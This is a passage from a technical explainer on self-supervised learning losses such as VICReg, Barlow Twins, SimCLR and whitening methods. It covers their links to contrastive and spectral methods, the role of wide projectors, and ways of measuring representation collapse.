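(Bardes and colleagues' table swaps the two column headings, as comparison with the original VSE++ results shows.) VICReg is more than two points ahead of Barlow Twins in both directions. Part of that lead may come from tuning, because Bardes and colleagues gave the image and text branches different regularisation weights. They consider this flexibility an advantage of VICReg, since Barlow Twins has no separate term for each branch.

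The VICReg paper also tests the method on ESC-50, a collection of short recordings of environmental sounds in 50 classes. One branch received the raw waveform and the other a spectrogram, an image of how the frequencies change over time. A linear classifier on the representations was 78.4% accurate with VICReg and 75.4% with Barlow Twins, while a network trained on the spectrograms with labels reached 72.7%. The validation set has only 400 recordings, so VICReg's lead over Barlow Twins amounts to 12 of them. The best methods for this dataset reach about 95%, using larger collections of sound or heavy augmentation. The comparisons on ImageNet and COCO are better evidence for regularising each branch separately.

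Researchers now use VICReg for pairs of data that no single encoder could process. *When to Align, When to Predict* (2026) applies it to images with captions, astronomical observations and different measurements of single cells. *Data-driven characterisation of variable source light curves with multimodal representation learning* (2026) applies it to astronomical objects whose brightness changes. The model splits each object's observations into two halves, which serve as the views, and combines several branches into one embedding. It computes the full VICReg loss on both the combined embedding and each branch's own embedding, so the loss penalizes a branch that collapses even if another supplies all the variance.

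## How do these losses relate to contrastive learning, whitening and spectral methods?

Contrastive methods push the embeddings of different inputs apart directly, whereas Barlow Twins and VICReg do so indirectly, by controlling the statistics of the embedding dimensions. For a single batch, the two approaches are nearly the same calculation.

### Contrastive learning and InfoNCE

SimCLR scales every embedding to length 1 and minimises a loss called *InfoNCE*. In a slightly simplified form, it is

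$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{b=1}^{n}\log\frac{e^{z_b^\top z_b'/\tau}}{e^{z_b^\top z_b'/\tau}+\sum_{c\neq b}e^{z_b^\top z_c/\tau}} .$$

The product $z_b^\top z_c$ measures how similar two embeddings are, from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. The loss falls as the two views of input $b$ become more similar, and rises as $b$ becomes more similar to the other inputs, which are called its *negatives*. (SimCLR also uses the second views of the other inputs as negatives.) With $\tau = 1$, this is the loss that Jing and colleagues analysed, restricted to embeddings of length 1.

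Complete collapse does not minimize the loss. A constant output makes all the exponentials equal, so the loss is $\log n$, or 7.6 for a batch of 2,048. At $\tau = 0.15$, the loss is 1.3 if the views of each input have the same output and different inputs have perpendicular outputs.

The constant $\tau$, called the *temperature*, determines how much the loss concentrates on the most similar negatives. At $\tau = 0.5$, the loss pushes away a negative with similarity 0.5 2.7 times as strongly as one with similarity 0, and at $\tau = 0.15$, 28 times as strongly. Some of these close negatives may show the same kind of object, in which case the loss pushes apart the embeddings of, for example, two different photographs of cats.

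### Two ways to multiply the same matrix

Put the embeddings of one view into a matrix $Z$ with $n$ rows, one per sample, and $d$ columns, one per dimension. The product $ZZ^\top$, called the Gram matrix, contains the similarity of every pair of samples. The product $Z^\top Z$ compares every pair of dimensions, and if the means are zero it is $n$ times the covariance matrix. The squares of all the entries have the same sum in both matrices:

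$$\lVert Z^\top Z\rVert_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}(Z^\top Z Z^\top Z) = \mathrm{tr}(Z Z^\top Z Z^\top) = \lVert ZZ^\top\rVert_F^2 .$$

The first and last steps use the definition of the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. The middle step moves the first factor inside the trace to the end, which doesn't change the trace.

We can check this on the four-sample batches from the first section. For the copied feature, $Z^\top Z$ has four entries of 4, and $4\times 4^2 = 64$. The Gram matrix has sixteen entries of 2 or −2, and $16\times 2^2 = 64$ as well. The table splits these sums into diagonal and off-diagonal entries:

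| Batch | Dimensions: off-diagonal | Dimensions: diagonal | Samples: off-diagonal | Samples: diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied feature | 32 | 32 | 48 | 16 |
| Copied feature, axes rotated by 45 degrees | 0 | 64 | 48 | 16 |
| Four spread-out points | 0 | 32 | 16 | 16 |

A decorrelation penalty uses the first column of numbers and a contrastive penalty uses the third. Both fall by 32 when the spread-out points replace the copied feature. They differ on the rotated batch, where the decorrelation penalty is already zero but the contrastive penalty is still 48. Rotating the axes doesn't change the similarity between samples, so a contrastive loss penalizes a lack of variation along any direction, whether or not it lines up with an axis. VICReg needs its variance term to penalize the rotated batch, because its decorrelation penalty is zero there.

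Garrido, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *On the Duality Between Contrastive and Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, turned the identity into a theorem about the off-diagonal sums. They call the sum over pairs of samples $L_c$ and the sum over pairs of dimensions $L_{nc}$. Subtracting the diagonals gives

$$L_{nc} + \sum_{j=1}^{d}\lVert \text{column } j\rVert^4 \;=\; L_c + \sum_{b=1}^{n}\lVert \text{row } b\rVert^4 .$$

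If every row has length 1 and every column has length $\sqrt{n/d}$, then $L_c$ and $L_{nc}$ differ only by the constant $n^2/d - n$. If a network's output always met both conditions, the two penalties would therefore have the same gradient throughout training, not just at the optimum.

Real methods meet only one condition. SimCLR fixes the lengths of the rows, Barlow Twins fixes the columns, and VICReg pushes the columns towards a common length. With only the rows fixed, Garrido and colleagues proved that

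$$L_{nc} - n + \frac{n^2}{d} \;\le\; L_c \;\le\; L_{nc} - n + n^2 .$$

For 2,048 samples and 8,192 dimensions, the guarantee is very loose, since $L_c$ could be anywhere from 1,536 below $L_{nc}$ to 4.2 million above it. In trained networks, however, Garrido and colleagues found that the sums of norms were less than ten times their lower bounds.

SimCLR also doesn't square its similarities, so its loss is lower for opposite embeddings than for perpendicular ones, although three or more vectors cannot all be opposite to one another. With unlimited negatives, the best embeddings spread evenly over a sphere, and in $d$ dimensions the similarity of two random inputs then has mean 0 and variance $1/d$. In 8,192 dimensions, the similarity is typically about 0.011 in magnitude, so nearly all pairs are close to perpendicular even without squaring. Replacing the similarities with their absolute values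 changed SimCLR's ImageNet accuracy from 68.61% to 68.71%.

### Closing the gap by tuning

To test the theory, Garrido and colleagues changed VICReg into a contrastive method step by step. They first replaced the squares in its covariance term with exponentials like those in InfoNCE. They then transposed the embedding matrix, so that the same formula compared samples instead of dimensions. All networks were ResNet-50s with 100 passes through ImageNet:

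| Method | What the penalty compares | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VICReg | Dimensions, with squares | 68.1% |
| VICReg with exponentials | Dimensions | 68.0% |
| Same, transposed | Samples | 67.9% |
| SimCLR, original settings | Samples | 66.3% |
| SimCLR, tuned | Samples | 68.6% |

Switching from dimensions to samples lowered performance by 0.1 points. SimCLR originally trailed by almost two points, but the gap disappeared with VICReg's projector, a temperature of 0.15 and a new learning rate. Part of the gap came from a bug in popular implementations of SimCLR, which collected embeddings from several processors in a way that divided the gradients by the number of processors. Correcting this made a significant difference.

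After 1,000 training passes, a version of SimCLR with standardised dimensions reached 72.6%, compared with 73.3% for VICReg. Garrido and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the difficulty of tuning such long runs, which is plausible but untested. The original SimCLR scored 69.3%, so most of the published gap between SimCLR and VICReg had little to do with whether a method compares samples or dimensions.

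### Hard whitening

A soft penalty makes correlated features costly. *Hard whitening* removes the correlations by calculation before measuring the distance between views. Ermolov, Siarohin and colleagues (2020), in *Whitening for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, introduced this approach as W-MSE, a year before VICReg:

1. Compute the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of a group of embeddings.
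2. Find a matrix $W$ with $W^\top W = \Sigma^{-1}$.
3. Replace each embedding $v$ with $W(v-\mu)$, which whitens the group.
4. Scale the results to length 1 and minimise the squared distance between views of the same image. The gradient passes through the whitening step as well.

One choice for $W$ is the symmetric inverse square root of the covariance. If $\Sigma = U\Lambda U^\top$, with eigenvectors in $U$ and eigenvalues in $\Lambda$, then $\Sigma^{-1/2} = U\Lambda^{-1/2}U^\top$. For the two features with correlation 0.9 from the first section, whose eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1, this gives

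$$\Sigma^{-1/2} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1.94 & -1.22 \\ -1.22 & 1.94 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix shrinks the point (1, 1) to about (0.73, 0.73) and stretches (1, −1) to about (3.16, −3.16). The less the embeddings vary in a direction, the more the matrix stretches them in that direction, along with any noise.

Ermolov and colleagues use a different solution, $W = L^{-1}$, where $L$ is the triangular matrix in the Cholesky factorisation $\Sigma = LL^\top$. In the example, this leaves the first feature unchanged and replaces the second with $(v_2 - 0.9\,v_1)/0.44$, which is the part of the second feature that the first cannot predict, rescaled to variance 1.

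Whitening adds little to training time. For $k$ dimensions and groups of $M$ samples, the number of operations grows as $k^3 + Mk^2$. Computing the covariance for a soft penalty also takes on the order of $Mk^2$ operations. On STL-10 images, one training step took 478 milliseconds with W-MSE, 459 with a contrastive loss and 602 with BYOL.

Instability is the bigger limitation, because the whitening matrix can change a lot from one batch to the next. Ermolov and colleagues therefore split each batch into groups with twice as many samples as embedding dimensions, put views of the same image in different groups, and whiten each group separately. They sometimes repeat this with several random splits and average the losses. Their embeddings have 64 or 128 dimensions on the smaller datasets. For the 8,192 dimensions of Barlow Twins and VICReg, the same rule would require groups of 16,384 samples,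 whereas the penalties in those methods work with batches of 2,048.

W-MSE is about as accurate as its competitors. The first four columns below are for a ResNet-18, and the last is for a ResNet-50 after 100 passes:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 91.80% | 66.83% | 90.51% | 48.84% | 66.5% |
| BYOL | 91.73% | 66.60% | 91.99% | 51.00% | 66.5% |
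| W-MSE, two views | 91.55% | 66.10% | 90.36% | 48.20% | – |
| W-MSE, four views | 91.99% | 67.64% | 91.75% | 49.22% | 69.4% |

With two views per image, W-MSE is slightly behind SimCLR on all four smaller datasets. It leads only with four views, which give six positive pairs per image. The extra views may also explain its ImageNet result, which is about 0.8 points above Barlow Twins and VICReg after 100 epochs.

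Ermolov and colleagues also combined whitening with a contrastive loss on CIFAR-10. Training diverged when they scaled the whitened embeddings to length 1. Without scaling, whitening lowered accuracy from 79.48% to 77.39%. Whitening is useful as a replacement for negatives, but it apparently doesn't help when combined with them.

### What whitening requires of the embedding

Whitening the output does not make the embedding white. Weng, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved in *An Investigation into Whitening Loss for Self-supervised Learning* that the loss only requires the embedding to have full rank. If both views agree on the two features with correlation 0.9, their whitened versions also agree and the loss is zero, so training has no reason to reduce the correlation. A soft penalty would continue to reduce it. Hard whitening therefore rules out exact dimensional collapse but allows a lot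 of redundancy in the embedding.

The proof splits the loss into two halves whose gradients add up to the gradient of the original loss. In each half, one view's whitening matrix acts as a predictor and the other view's whitened output is a fixed target. This resembles the stop-gradient in SimSiam, except that here the target always has full rank.

The choice of $W$ also matters. In tests on CIFAR-10, the symmetric root and the Cholesky factor both kept the rank high, but *PCA whitening*, $W = \Lambda^{-1/2}U^\top$, did not prevent dimensional collapse, even though all three produce perfectly white outputs. A likely reason is that PCA whitening uses the eigenvectors as axes, and these can change sign or order between batches, so the target keeps changing. The whitened output was also a much worse representation than the encoder's output, which was far from white.

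Weng and colleagues then proposed *channel whitening*, which decorrelates samples instead of dimensions. This is the contrastive counterpart of ordinary whitening, and it works better with small batches.

Whitening does not have to be exact to prevent collapse. *Modulate Your Spectrum in Self-Supervised Learning* (Weng, Ni and colleagues, 2023) multiplies the embeddings' component along each eigenvector of their covariance matrix by $\lambda^{-p}$, which changes the eigenvalue from $\lambda$ to $\lambda^{1-2p}$. Whitening is the case $p = 0.5$. Accuracy remained high at 0.45 and 0.55, but the embeddings collapsed when $p$ was further from 0.5. For eigenvalues 1.9 and 0.1, the ratio of the larger to the smaller after the transformation is 1 at $p = 0.5$, 1.3 at 0.45 and 4.4 at 0.25.

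Computing eigenvectors can be numerically unstable when some eigenvalues are tiny. Newton's method approximates the inverse square root of the covariance matrix without computing eigenvectors, but on its own it led to severe dimensional collapse. Weng and colleagues fixed this by adding a penalty on the transformed output, and proved that the combination drives the embedding's eigenvalues towards equality. Their method combines hard and soft whitening.

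### VICReg as information maximisation

Whitening and covariance penalties use only variances and covariances. In *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Variance-Invariance-Covariance Regularization* (2023), Shwartz-Ziv, Balestriero and colleagues examined the assumptions under which these methods maximise the information that one view's embedding $Z$ contains about the other view $X'$. Unlike the information-bottleneck derivation of Barlow Twins, their argument does not assume that the embeddings as a whole are Gaussian.

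In a deterministic network with continuous outputs, the information is infinite. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues therefore put the randomness into the data. They treat each image as the centre of a small Gaussian cloud of similar images, and assume that the clouds don't overlap. They also assume that the network is piecewise affine, meaning that it acts as a matrix multiplication plus a constant within each small region, as networks with ReLU activations do. Each cloud then leaves the network as a Gaussian with some mean $\mu(x)$ and covariance $\Sigma(x)$, and up to a constant

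$$I(Z;X') \;\ge\; H(Z) - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\mu(x)-\mu(x')\rVert^2 + \log(|\Sigma(x)|\,|\Sigma(x')|)\big].$$

The squared distance is VICReg's invariance term. The entropy $H(Z)$ of a mixture of many Gaussians has no simple formula, so the derivation replaces it with the entropy of a single Gaussian with the same covariance. With the variances fixed, this entropy is highest when all covariances are zero, which gives the covariance term. The derivation then replaces the logarithms of the variances with the variances to avoid instability near zero, and identifies the result with the variance term.

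The derivation replaces $H(Z)$ with an upper bound, and raising an upper bound does not necessarily raise the entropy. For example, suppose a feature is close to 1 for half the images and close to −1 for the rest, with a standard deviation of 0.01 within each group. Its entropy is 3.9 nats below that of a Gaussian with the same variance, but the approximation gives both the same value. The approximation also keeps increasing with variance, so the derivation does not explain why VICReg's hinge penalty is zero once the standard deviation reaches 1.

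Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues tested their assumptions by adding Gaussian noise to images. The outputs of a ResNet-50 passed a normality test only when the noise was small. Distances between images in several datasets were well above zero, so slightly noisy copies of different images need not overlap. But VICReg trains on crops and colour changes, which alter an image far more than slight noise does.

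They also replaced VICReg's variance and covariance terms with better estimates of entropy, which raised accuracy by 0.4 to 2.8 points on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. An estimate based on the log-determinant did better than a lower-bound estimate in four of the five comparisons, even though it is an upper bound and, in theory, a lower bound should work best.

### A bound on later errors

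Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues also derived a bound on the error of a linear model trained on the representation. Suppose there are $m$ unlabelled pairs of views and $k$ labelled examples, and both views in a pair would have the same label. With high probability, the expected error is at most

$$\underbrace{\mathcal{I}}_{\text{invariance}} + \frac{2}{\sqrt m}\lVert P_uY_u\rVert_F + \frac{1}{\sqrt k}\lVert P_lY_l\rVert_F + \frac{2\mathcal{R}}{\sqrt m} + Q .$$

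$\mathcal{I}$ is the average distance between the two views' representations. $P_uY_u$ is the part of the unlabelled data's unknown labels that no weighted sum of the features can reproduce, and $P_lY_l$ is the same for the labelled data. $\mathcal{R}$ measures how flexible the encoder is, and $Q$ vanishes as both datasets grow. $\mathcal{R}$ is divided by $\sqrt m$, not $\sqrt k$, so plentiful unlabelled data can make up for a flexible encoder.

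Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues argue that VICReg lowers the label terms by raising the rank of the features. Since the labels $Y_u$ are unknown, they use the bound $\lVert P_uY_u\rVert_F \le \lVert P_u\rVert_F\lVert Y_u\rVert_F$, where $\lVert P_u\rVert_F = \sqrt{m - \text{rank}}$. With $m = 1.28$ million images, raising the rank from 1 to 2,048 reduces $\lVert P_u\rVert_F$ by less than 0.1%. Rank alone therefore explains very little of any reduction in the label terms, which depends on how well the features line up with the labels.

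### Eigenvectors of a graph

Which features a method learns depends on which inputs it treats as similar. Balestriero and LeCun (2022), in *Contrastive and Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Recover Global and Local Spectral Embedding Methods*, describe these relations as a graph. Every view is a node, and an edge joins two views of the same input. Let $G_{ij}$ be 1 if an edge joins $i$ and $j$ and 0 otherwise, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix with the number of edges at each node. The graph's *Laplacian* is $L = D - G$, and the invariance term becomes

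$$\sum_{i,j}G_{ij}\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2 = 2\,\mathrm{tr}(Z^\top LZ).$$

To find the optimum, Balestriero and LeCun replace VICReg's hinge with $(1-\mathrm{Var}_i)^2$ and give the variance and covariance terms the same weight $\alpha$. They also let every embedding take any value, as if the network could produce any output for any view. With $N$ views and an invariance weight of $\gamma$, the best $d$-dimensional embedding then consists of the $d$ leading eigenvectors of

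$$I - \frac1N\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top - \frac{\gamma}{\alpha}L ,$$

each multiplied by $\sqrt{\lambda N}$, where $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. (If $\lambda$ is negative, the feature is zero.)

Take two images with two views each, in the order $a, a', b, b'$, and let $\gamma/\alpha = 0.1$:

| Eigenvector, up to scale | Eigenvalue of $L$ | Eigenvalue of the combined matrix |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
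| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 2 | 0.8 |
| (1, −1, −1, 1) | 2 | 0.8 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 |

A one-dimensional embedding uses the first row, which places both views of one image at 1 and both views of the other at −1. A two-dimensional embedding must add a feature with variance 0.8 that separates views of the same image. If $\gamma/\alpha$ is 0.5 or more, that feature disappears, leaving the embedding with one direction.

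In this example, the other selections of eigenvectors are saddle points, although Balestriero and LeCun state that they are local minima. With $\alpha = 1$, the one-dimensional embedding $\sqrt{0.8}\,(1,-1,1,-1)$ has a loss of 0.36, and adding a small multiple $t$ of (1, 1, −1, −1) lowers the loss to $0.36 - 0.4t^2 + t^4$. Gradient descent can therefore escape. In Balestriero and LeCun's own simulations with 512 points, it reached the predicted optimum from random starting positions.

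With more images, the optimum is no longer unique. Suppose there are three, two of cats and one of a dog. A single feature can separate any one image from the other two with no invariance penalty, so the loss does not favour the feature that separates cats from dogs. If we add one edge between a view of the first cat and a view of the second, the best feature does separate them, with a value of 0.71 for all four cat views and −1.41 for both dog views.

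ImageNet has more than a million images, so without such edges there would be more than a million uncorrelated features on which the views agree perfectly. Any 8,192 of them would be optimal, including the memorised random values described in the section on Barlow Twins. Learning useful features requires something that links different images, such as crops that look alike or a network that cannot easily produce different outputs for similar images.

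*Spectral Ghost in Representation Learning* links these losses to spectral methods by considering the distribution of all possible views rather than a finite set. It takes the ratio of how often two views come from the same input to how often they would occur together by chance, and shows that idealised versions of Barlow Twins, VICReg and BYOL all recover the leading eigenvectors of this ratio. For Barlow Twins, the result assumes full whitening, whereas the actual method only standardises each dimension.

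The graph also determines which tasks the features can solve. Balestriero and LeCun proved that a linear model can fit a set of labels perfectly if the labels are combinations of the graph's relevant eigenvectors, whichever of the three losses produced the embedding. They relate VICReg to Laplacian eigenmaps, an older method for drawing graphs in few dimensions, Barlow Twins to canonical correlation analysis, and SimCLR to methods that preserve distances between points. (If the edges join successive video frames, the result is close to slow feature analysis.)

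The methods differ when the graph does not match the task. In Balestriero and LeCun's analysis, SimCLR and Barlow Twins keep only as many directions as the graph's rank, while VICReg can keep more if its invariance weight is low. They therefore recommend VICReg in these cases. Whether the extra directions help depends on what they describe. In a graph that joins all images of a class, they can describe differences within the class, but in the four-view example they describe only the random alterations.

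### From the optimum to training

The spectral results apply to embeddings that can move freely, so they do not determine what a particular network learns or how quickly. BYOL's loss, for example, allows collapse, so in *Spectral Ghost* BYOL reaches the same eigenvectors only through its update rule, with a linear predictor and exact updates. Methods with the same optimum over the whole dataset can still behave differently on small batches, where the estimates of Barlow Twins and VICReg are biased.

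In Ermolov and colleagues' experiments on STL-10, W-MSE with four views was ahead of BYOL after 20 epochs, with 79.98% accuracy compared with 73.24%. After 2,000 epochs the two were nearly equal, at 91.75% for W-MSE and 91.99% for BYOL.

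## Why is the loss applied after a wide projector, and what reaches the features that are used?

The spectral theory describes the embeddings, which practitioners discard after training. Later tasks use the encoder's output, which has only 2,048 dimensions in a ResNet-50. Yet both VICReg and Barlow Twins learn better representations when the embedding is much wider than that. Bardes and colleagues varied the width of VICReg's projector, changing its hidden and output layers together, and trained each network for 100 passes through ImageNet:

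| Projector width | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| 256 | 55.9% |
| 512 | 59.2% |
| 1,024 | 62.4% |
| 2,048 | 65.1% |
| 4,096 | 67.3% |
| 8,192 | 68.6% |
| 16,384 | 68.8% |

Zbontar and colleagues widened only the last layer of the Barlow Twins projector, and accuracy was still rising at the largest width they tried. BYOL and SimCLR level off much earlier. When they gave BYOL the same projector as Barlow Twins and a matching predictor, its accuracy fell from 74.1% to 72.3%, so extra parameters alone don't explain the benefit of widening.

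Some of the gain from widening the embedding may come from the loss weights, since width changes the balance between the loss terms. In *Variance Covariance Regularization Enforces Pairwise Independence in Self-Supervised Representations*, Mialon, Balestriero and LeCun (2022) scaled VICReg's covariance weight with the square root of the width. Their accuracy rose 4.9 points, from 63.5% at 512 dimensions to 68.4% at 8,192, compared with 9.4 points for Bardes and colleagues over the same range. The comparison is rough because other training settings also differed, but width clearly still helps after the adjustment.

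The size of the embedding relative to the representation may also matter. Bardes and colleagues kept the embedding at 8,192 dimensions while widening the encoder. Going from a double-width ResNet-50 to a quadruple-width one, whose representation also has 8,192 dimensions, raised accuracy only from 75.5% to 75.6%. Widening the encoder's internal layers while keeping 2,048 outputs raised accuracy from 74.7% to 76.0%, with fewer parameters. Perhaps the projector could no longer expand the 8,192-dimensional representation, but they did not try a wider projector.

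### More embedding dimensions than features

A linear projector cannot use the extra width. If it computes 8,192 weighted sums of 2,048 features, the covariance matrix of those sums has rank at most 2,048, so at least 6,144 of its eigenvalues are zero. A non-linear projector can use the extra width because two functions of the same feature may be uncorrelated. For example, if $x$ takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, the covariance of $x$ and $x^2$ is zero.

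This happens in trained networks. In the RankMe paper, Garrido and colleagues found effective ranks above 2,048 when they trained VICReg on iNaturalist with 8,192-dimensional embeddings. They capped these values at 2,048, the dimension of the representation, because the embeddings still lie on a curved surface with no more dimensions than that.

Bardes and colleagues intend the projector to do two things. It should remove the information that differs between the two views, and it should expand the representation non-linearly so that decorrelating the embedding reduces all dependence between the representation's features, not only their correlation. Mialon and colleagues developed the second idea into a mathematical argument.

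### From uncorrelated embeddings to independent features

Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation, because it requires every function of one feature to be uncorrelated with every function of the other. For example, if $x$ is as above and $y = x^2$, their covariance is zero even though $x$ determines $y$. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, leaves $y$ unchanged, but the correlation between $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $y$ is 0.5. A covariance penalty after the ReLU therefore detects a dependence that the same penalty on $x$ and $y$ would miss.

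The *Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC) extends this test to many functions at once. For features $x_i$ and $x_j$ measured on $n$ samples, it is

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(x_i,x_j) = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(K_iHK_jH).$$

The matrix $K_i$ contains the similarity of every pair of samples, computed from feature $i$ alone, and $H$ subtracts the means. With a rich enough measure of similarity, such as a Gaussian function of distance, the population value is zero exactly when the features are independent.

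Suppose the projector applies the same $L$ functions, together called $g$, to each feature separately. If $K_i = g(x_i)g(x_i)^\top$, the criterion becomes

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(x_i,x_j) = \big\lVert \mathrm{Cov}\big(g(x_i),g(x_j)\big)\big\rVert_F^2 .$$

This is a sum of squared covariances between embedding dimensions, which VICReg already penalises. If $L = 1$, the covariance penalty is proportional to the total HSIC over all pairs of features. With more functions, the penalty also includes covariances between functions of the same feature, which don't measure dependence between features. But a single function can detect only some kinds of dependence, while many random functions come close to a complete test. On this account, a wider projector helps because it supplies more functions.

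A real projector also mixes the features, so Mialon and colleagues considered a linear layer with random weights. If the layer is wide, the weight vectors of different input features are nearly perpendicular, so the layer roughly preserves the sum of squared covariances. If the features also have equal variance, penalising covariance after the layer decorrelates the features before it. Mialon and colleagues then worked back through the projector one layer at a time and concluded that the penalty makes every pair of features in the representation independent.

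That conclusion does not follow in general, because independence after a linear layer does not guarantee independence before it. A rotation, for example, preserves decorrelation but not independence. The two features of the points (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) are independent. Rotating the points by 45 degrees gives $(\sqrt2, 0)$, $(0, -\sqrt2)$, $(0, \sqrt2)$ and $(-\sqrt2, 0)$, whose features are still uncorrelated, but each is zero exactly when the other is not. The argument works for functions of single features but is only suggestive for a projector with several layers.

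It also assumes random weights, whereas VICReg trains its projector. A trained projector could decorrelate its outputs without changing the representation. Mialon and colleagues conjecture that this doesn't happen because training changes the projector mainly to satisfy the invariance term, and the weights of a wide network need to move only a little from their random starting values.

### Tests of the independence argument

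Mialon and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different projectors and measured the average HSIC between features of the representation. Computing it for all 2,048 features would have been too expensive, so they used ten. The projectors below were all 8,192 wide, and the program redrew the random ones at every training step:

| Projector | Average HSIC | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
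| None | 0.48 | 48.6% |
| Random, linear | 0.14 | 53.6% |
| Random, one layer | 0.06 | 50.9% |
| Random, two layers | 0.63 | 53.3% |
| Random, three layers | 0.56 | 52.8% |
| Learned, one layer | 0.17 | 58.4% |
| Learned, two layers | 0.36 | 65.1% |
| Learned, three layers | 0.30 | 68.4% |

A single random layer gives the lowest dependence, as the theory predicts. Two or three random layers give higher dependence than no projector, which suggests that the layer-by-layer argument also fails in practice. In theory, a random linear projector can only decorrelate the features, but it surprisingly gives less than half the dependence of VICReg's usual three-layer projector. Much of the reduction in dependence evidently doesn't require non-linear functions.

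Independence also explains little of the gain from very wide embeddings. With a learned projector, HSIC fell from 0.42 at 512 dimensions to 0.33 at 2,048. Widening to 8,192 dimensions lowered it only to 0.31, but accuracy rose by another 1.8 points. When Mialon and colleagues raised the covariance weight at a width of 2,048, HSIC moved between 0.28 and 0.42 without a clear trend. They suggest that under a heavier penalty, the projector does the decorrelating instead of the encoder.

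All the random projectors stayed below 55% accuracy, so the projector must need training to do its other job, removing what differs between views. Less dependence does not reliably mean higher accuracy across training methods either. In a separate comparison, Barlow Twins had a lower HSIC than VICReg (0.30 against 0.39) but slightly lower accuracy (67.8% against 68.4%). Only 38% of feature pairs from Barlow Twins and 34% from VICReg passed a test of independence, so "enforces" in the paper's title is too strong for trained networks.

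The evidence for this argument is stronger on a simpler problem, *independent component analysis*, the task of recovering separate sources, such as overlapping voices, from mixtures of them. Mialon and colleagues trained a linear encoder by applying VICReg's variance and covariance penalties to the output of a random projector, without an invariance term. On artificial signals, the recovered sources had a correlation of 0.999 with the true ones, compared with 0.807 for whitening alone. A learned projector failed to recover the sources. When the mixtures also passed through non-linear functions, the correlation was 0.847 with the random projector and 0.979 with a method designed for independent component analysis.

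The theory led to one practical improvement. Mialon and colleagues replaced the means and standard deviations in the projector's batch normalisation with random draws, to make its functions more varied. VICReg's accuracy rose from 68.4% to 69.1%, although HSIC did not fall.

### How much of the collapse reaches the encoder

Garrido and colleagues measured accuracy both before and after the projector, which shows how far the encoder is shielded from a poor embedding. In one series, they varied only VICReg's covariance weight, with 2,048-dimensional embeddings:

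| Covariance weight | ImageNet, embedding | ImageNet, representation | Car models, representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 26.4% | 63.9% | 52.6% |
| 0.5 | 36.9% | 65.7% | 55.8% |
| 1 | 56.3% | 67.3% | 58.9% |
| 4 | 59.7% | 68.2% | 55.7% |
| 16 | 59.2% | 67.8% | 51.1% |

Lowering the weight from 4 to 0.3 reduced ImageNet accuracy by 33 points for the embedding but only four for the representation. The embedding does poorly on tasks that need fine detail, even with good weights. At a weight of 4, it identified car models with 12.0% accuracy, compared with 55.7% for the representation.

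*On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* suggests that the encoder loses less rank because the drop is concentrated in the layer whose output enters the loss. When SimCLR has no projector, the last block of the ResNet loses many directions, while the block before it has nearly the same singular values as in a network with a projector. With a projector, the drop occurs in the projector's last layer, which practitioners discard.

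The study's theory covers linear layers trained with InfoNCE. For a layer $h = Wx$, let $p$ be an eigenvector of the output covariance with eigenvalue $\lambda$. Then

$$\lambda_{\min}\lVert W^\top p\rVert^2 \;\le\; \lambda \;\le\; \lambda_{\max}\lVert W^\top p\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the input covariance. If the inputs vary in every direction, an output direction can be completely flat only if $W^\top p = 0$, so the fault lies in that layer's weights.

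A decorrelation loss does not remove the need for a projector. The study reports that Barlow Twins without a projector has worse dimensional collapse than SimCLR without one, even though its loss then penalises correlations in the representation directly. The evidence is a single plot of singular values, and the text and caption are inconsistent about whether the SimCLR network in it had a projector. Part of the drop in singular values may come from differences in feature scale, which the Barlow Twins loss does not control, because even uncorrelated features have uneven singular values if their variances are very different.

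As a remedy, the study adds a penalty $\lVert WW^\top - I\rVert^2$ on the weights of the last layer. This raised the small singular values but did not substitute for the projector. On CIFAR-100, SimCLR's nearest-neighbour accuracy was 56.3% with a projector, 52.8% without one, and 53.1% with the penalty but no projector. Low rank in the last layer therefore seems to be only a small part of what goes wrong without a projector.

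### Measuring collapse

Researchers commonly monitor four quantities, at the embedding, the representation or both:

1. The standard deviation of each dimension, averaged over dimensions. For embeddings scaled to length 1, a healthy value is about $1/\sqrt d$.
2. The average squared correlation between different dimensions.
3. The singular values of the covariance matrix, plotted from largest to smallest. A steep drop marks the point beyond which directions are hardly used.
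4. The effective rank, which condenses this curve into one number.

No single number is enough. The following values are for artificial representations with 2,048 features, ignoring sampling error. The effective rank is that of the covariance matrix:

| Features | Average standard deviation | Average squared correlation | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, all with variance 1 | 1 | 0 | 2,048 |
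| 1,024 pairs of identical features | 1 | 0.0005 | 1,024 |
| All copies of one feature | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Independent, but half with standard deviation 0.01 | 0.505 | 0 | 1,025 |
| All constant | 0 | Undefined | Undefined |

The identical pairs make half of the features redundant, but they are easy to miss because the average squared correlation is only 0.0005, about what chance would produce for independent features in a batch of 2,048. Effective rank detects the redundancy, but it needs more samples than a typical training batch provides. Garrido and colleagues used 25,600 images, and found that 10,000 gave more than 95% of the final value for 2,048-dimensional embeddings.

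### Does a high rank predict accuracy?

The argument for using rank to choose between networks starts from the fact that a linear probe's outputs cannot have a higher rank than the features, apart from one extra direction for the constant term. Low rank therefore limits how well the probe can fit labels with many classes. Once the rank exceeds the number of classes, this argument is no longer a reason to expect further gains.

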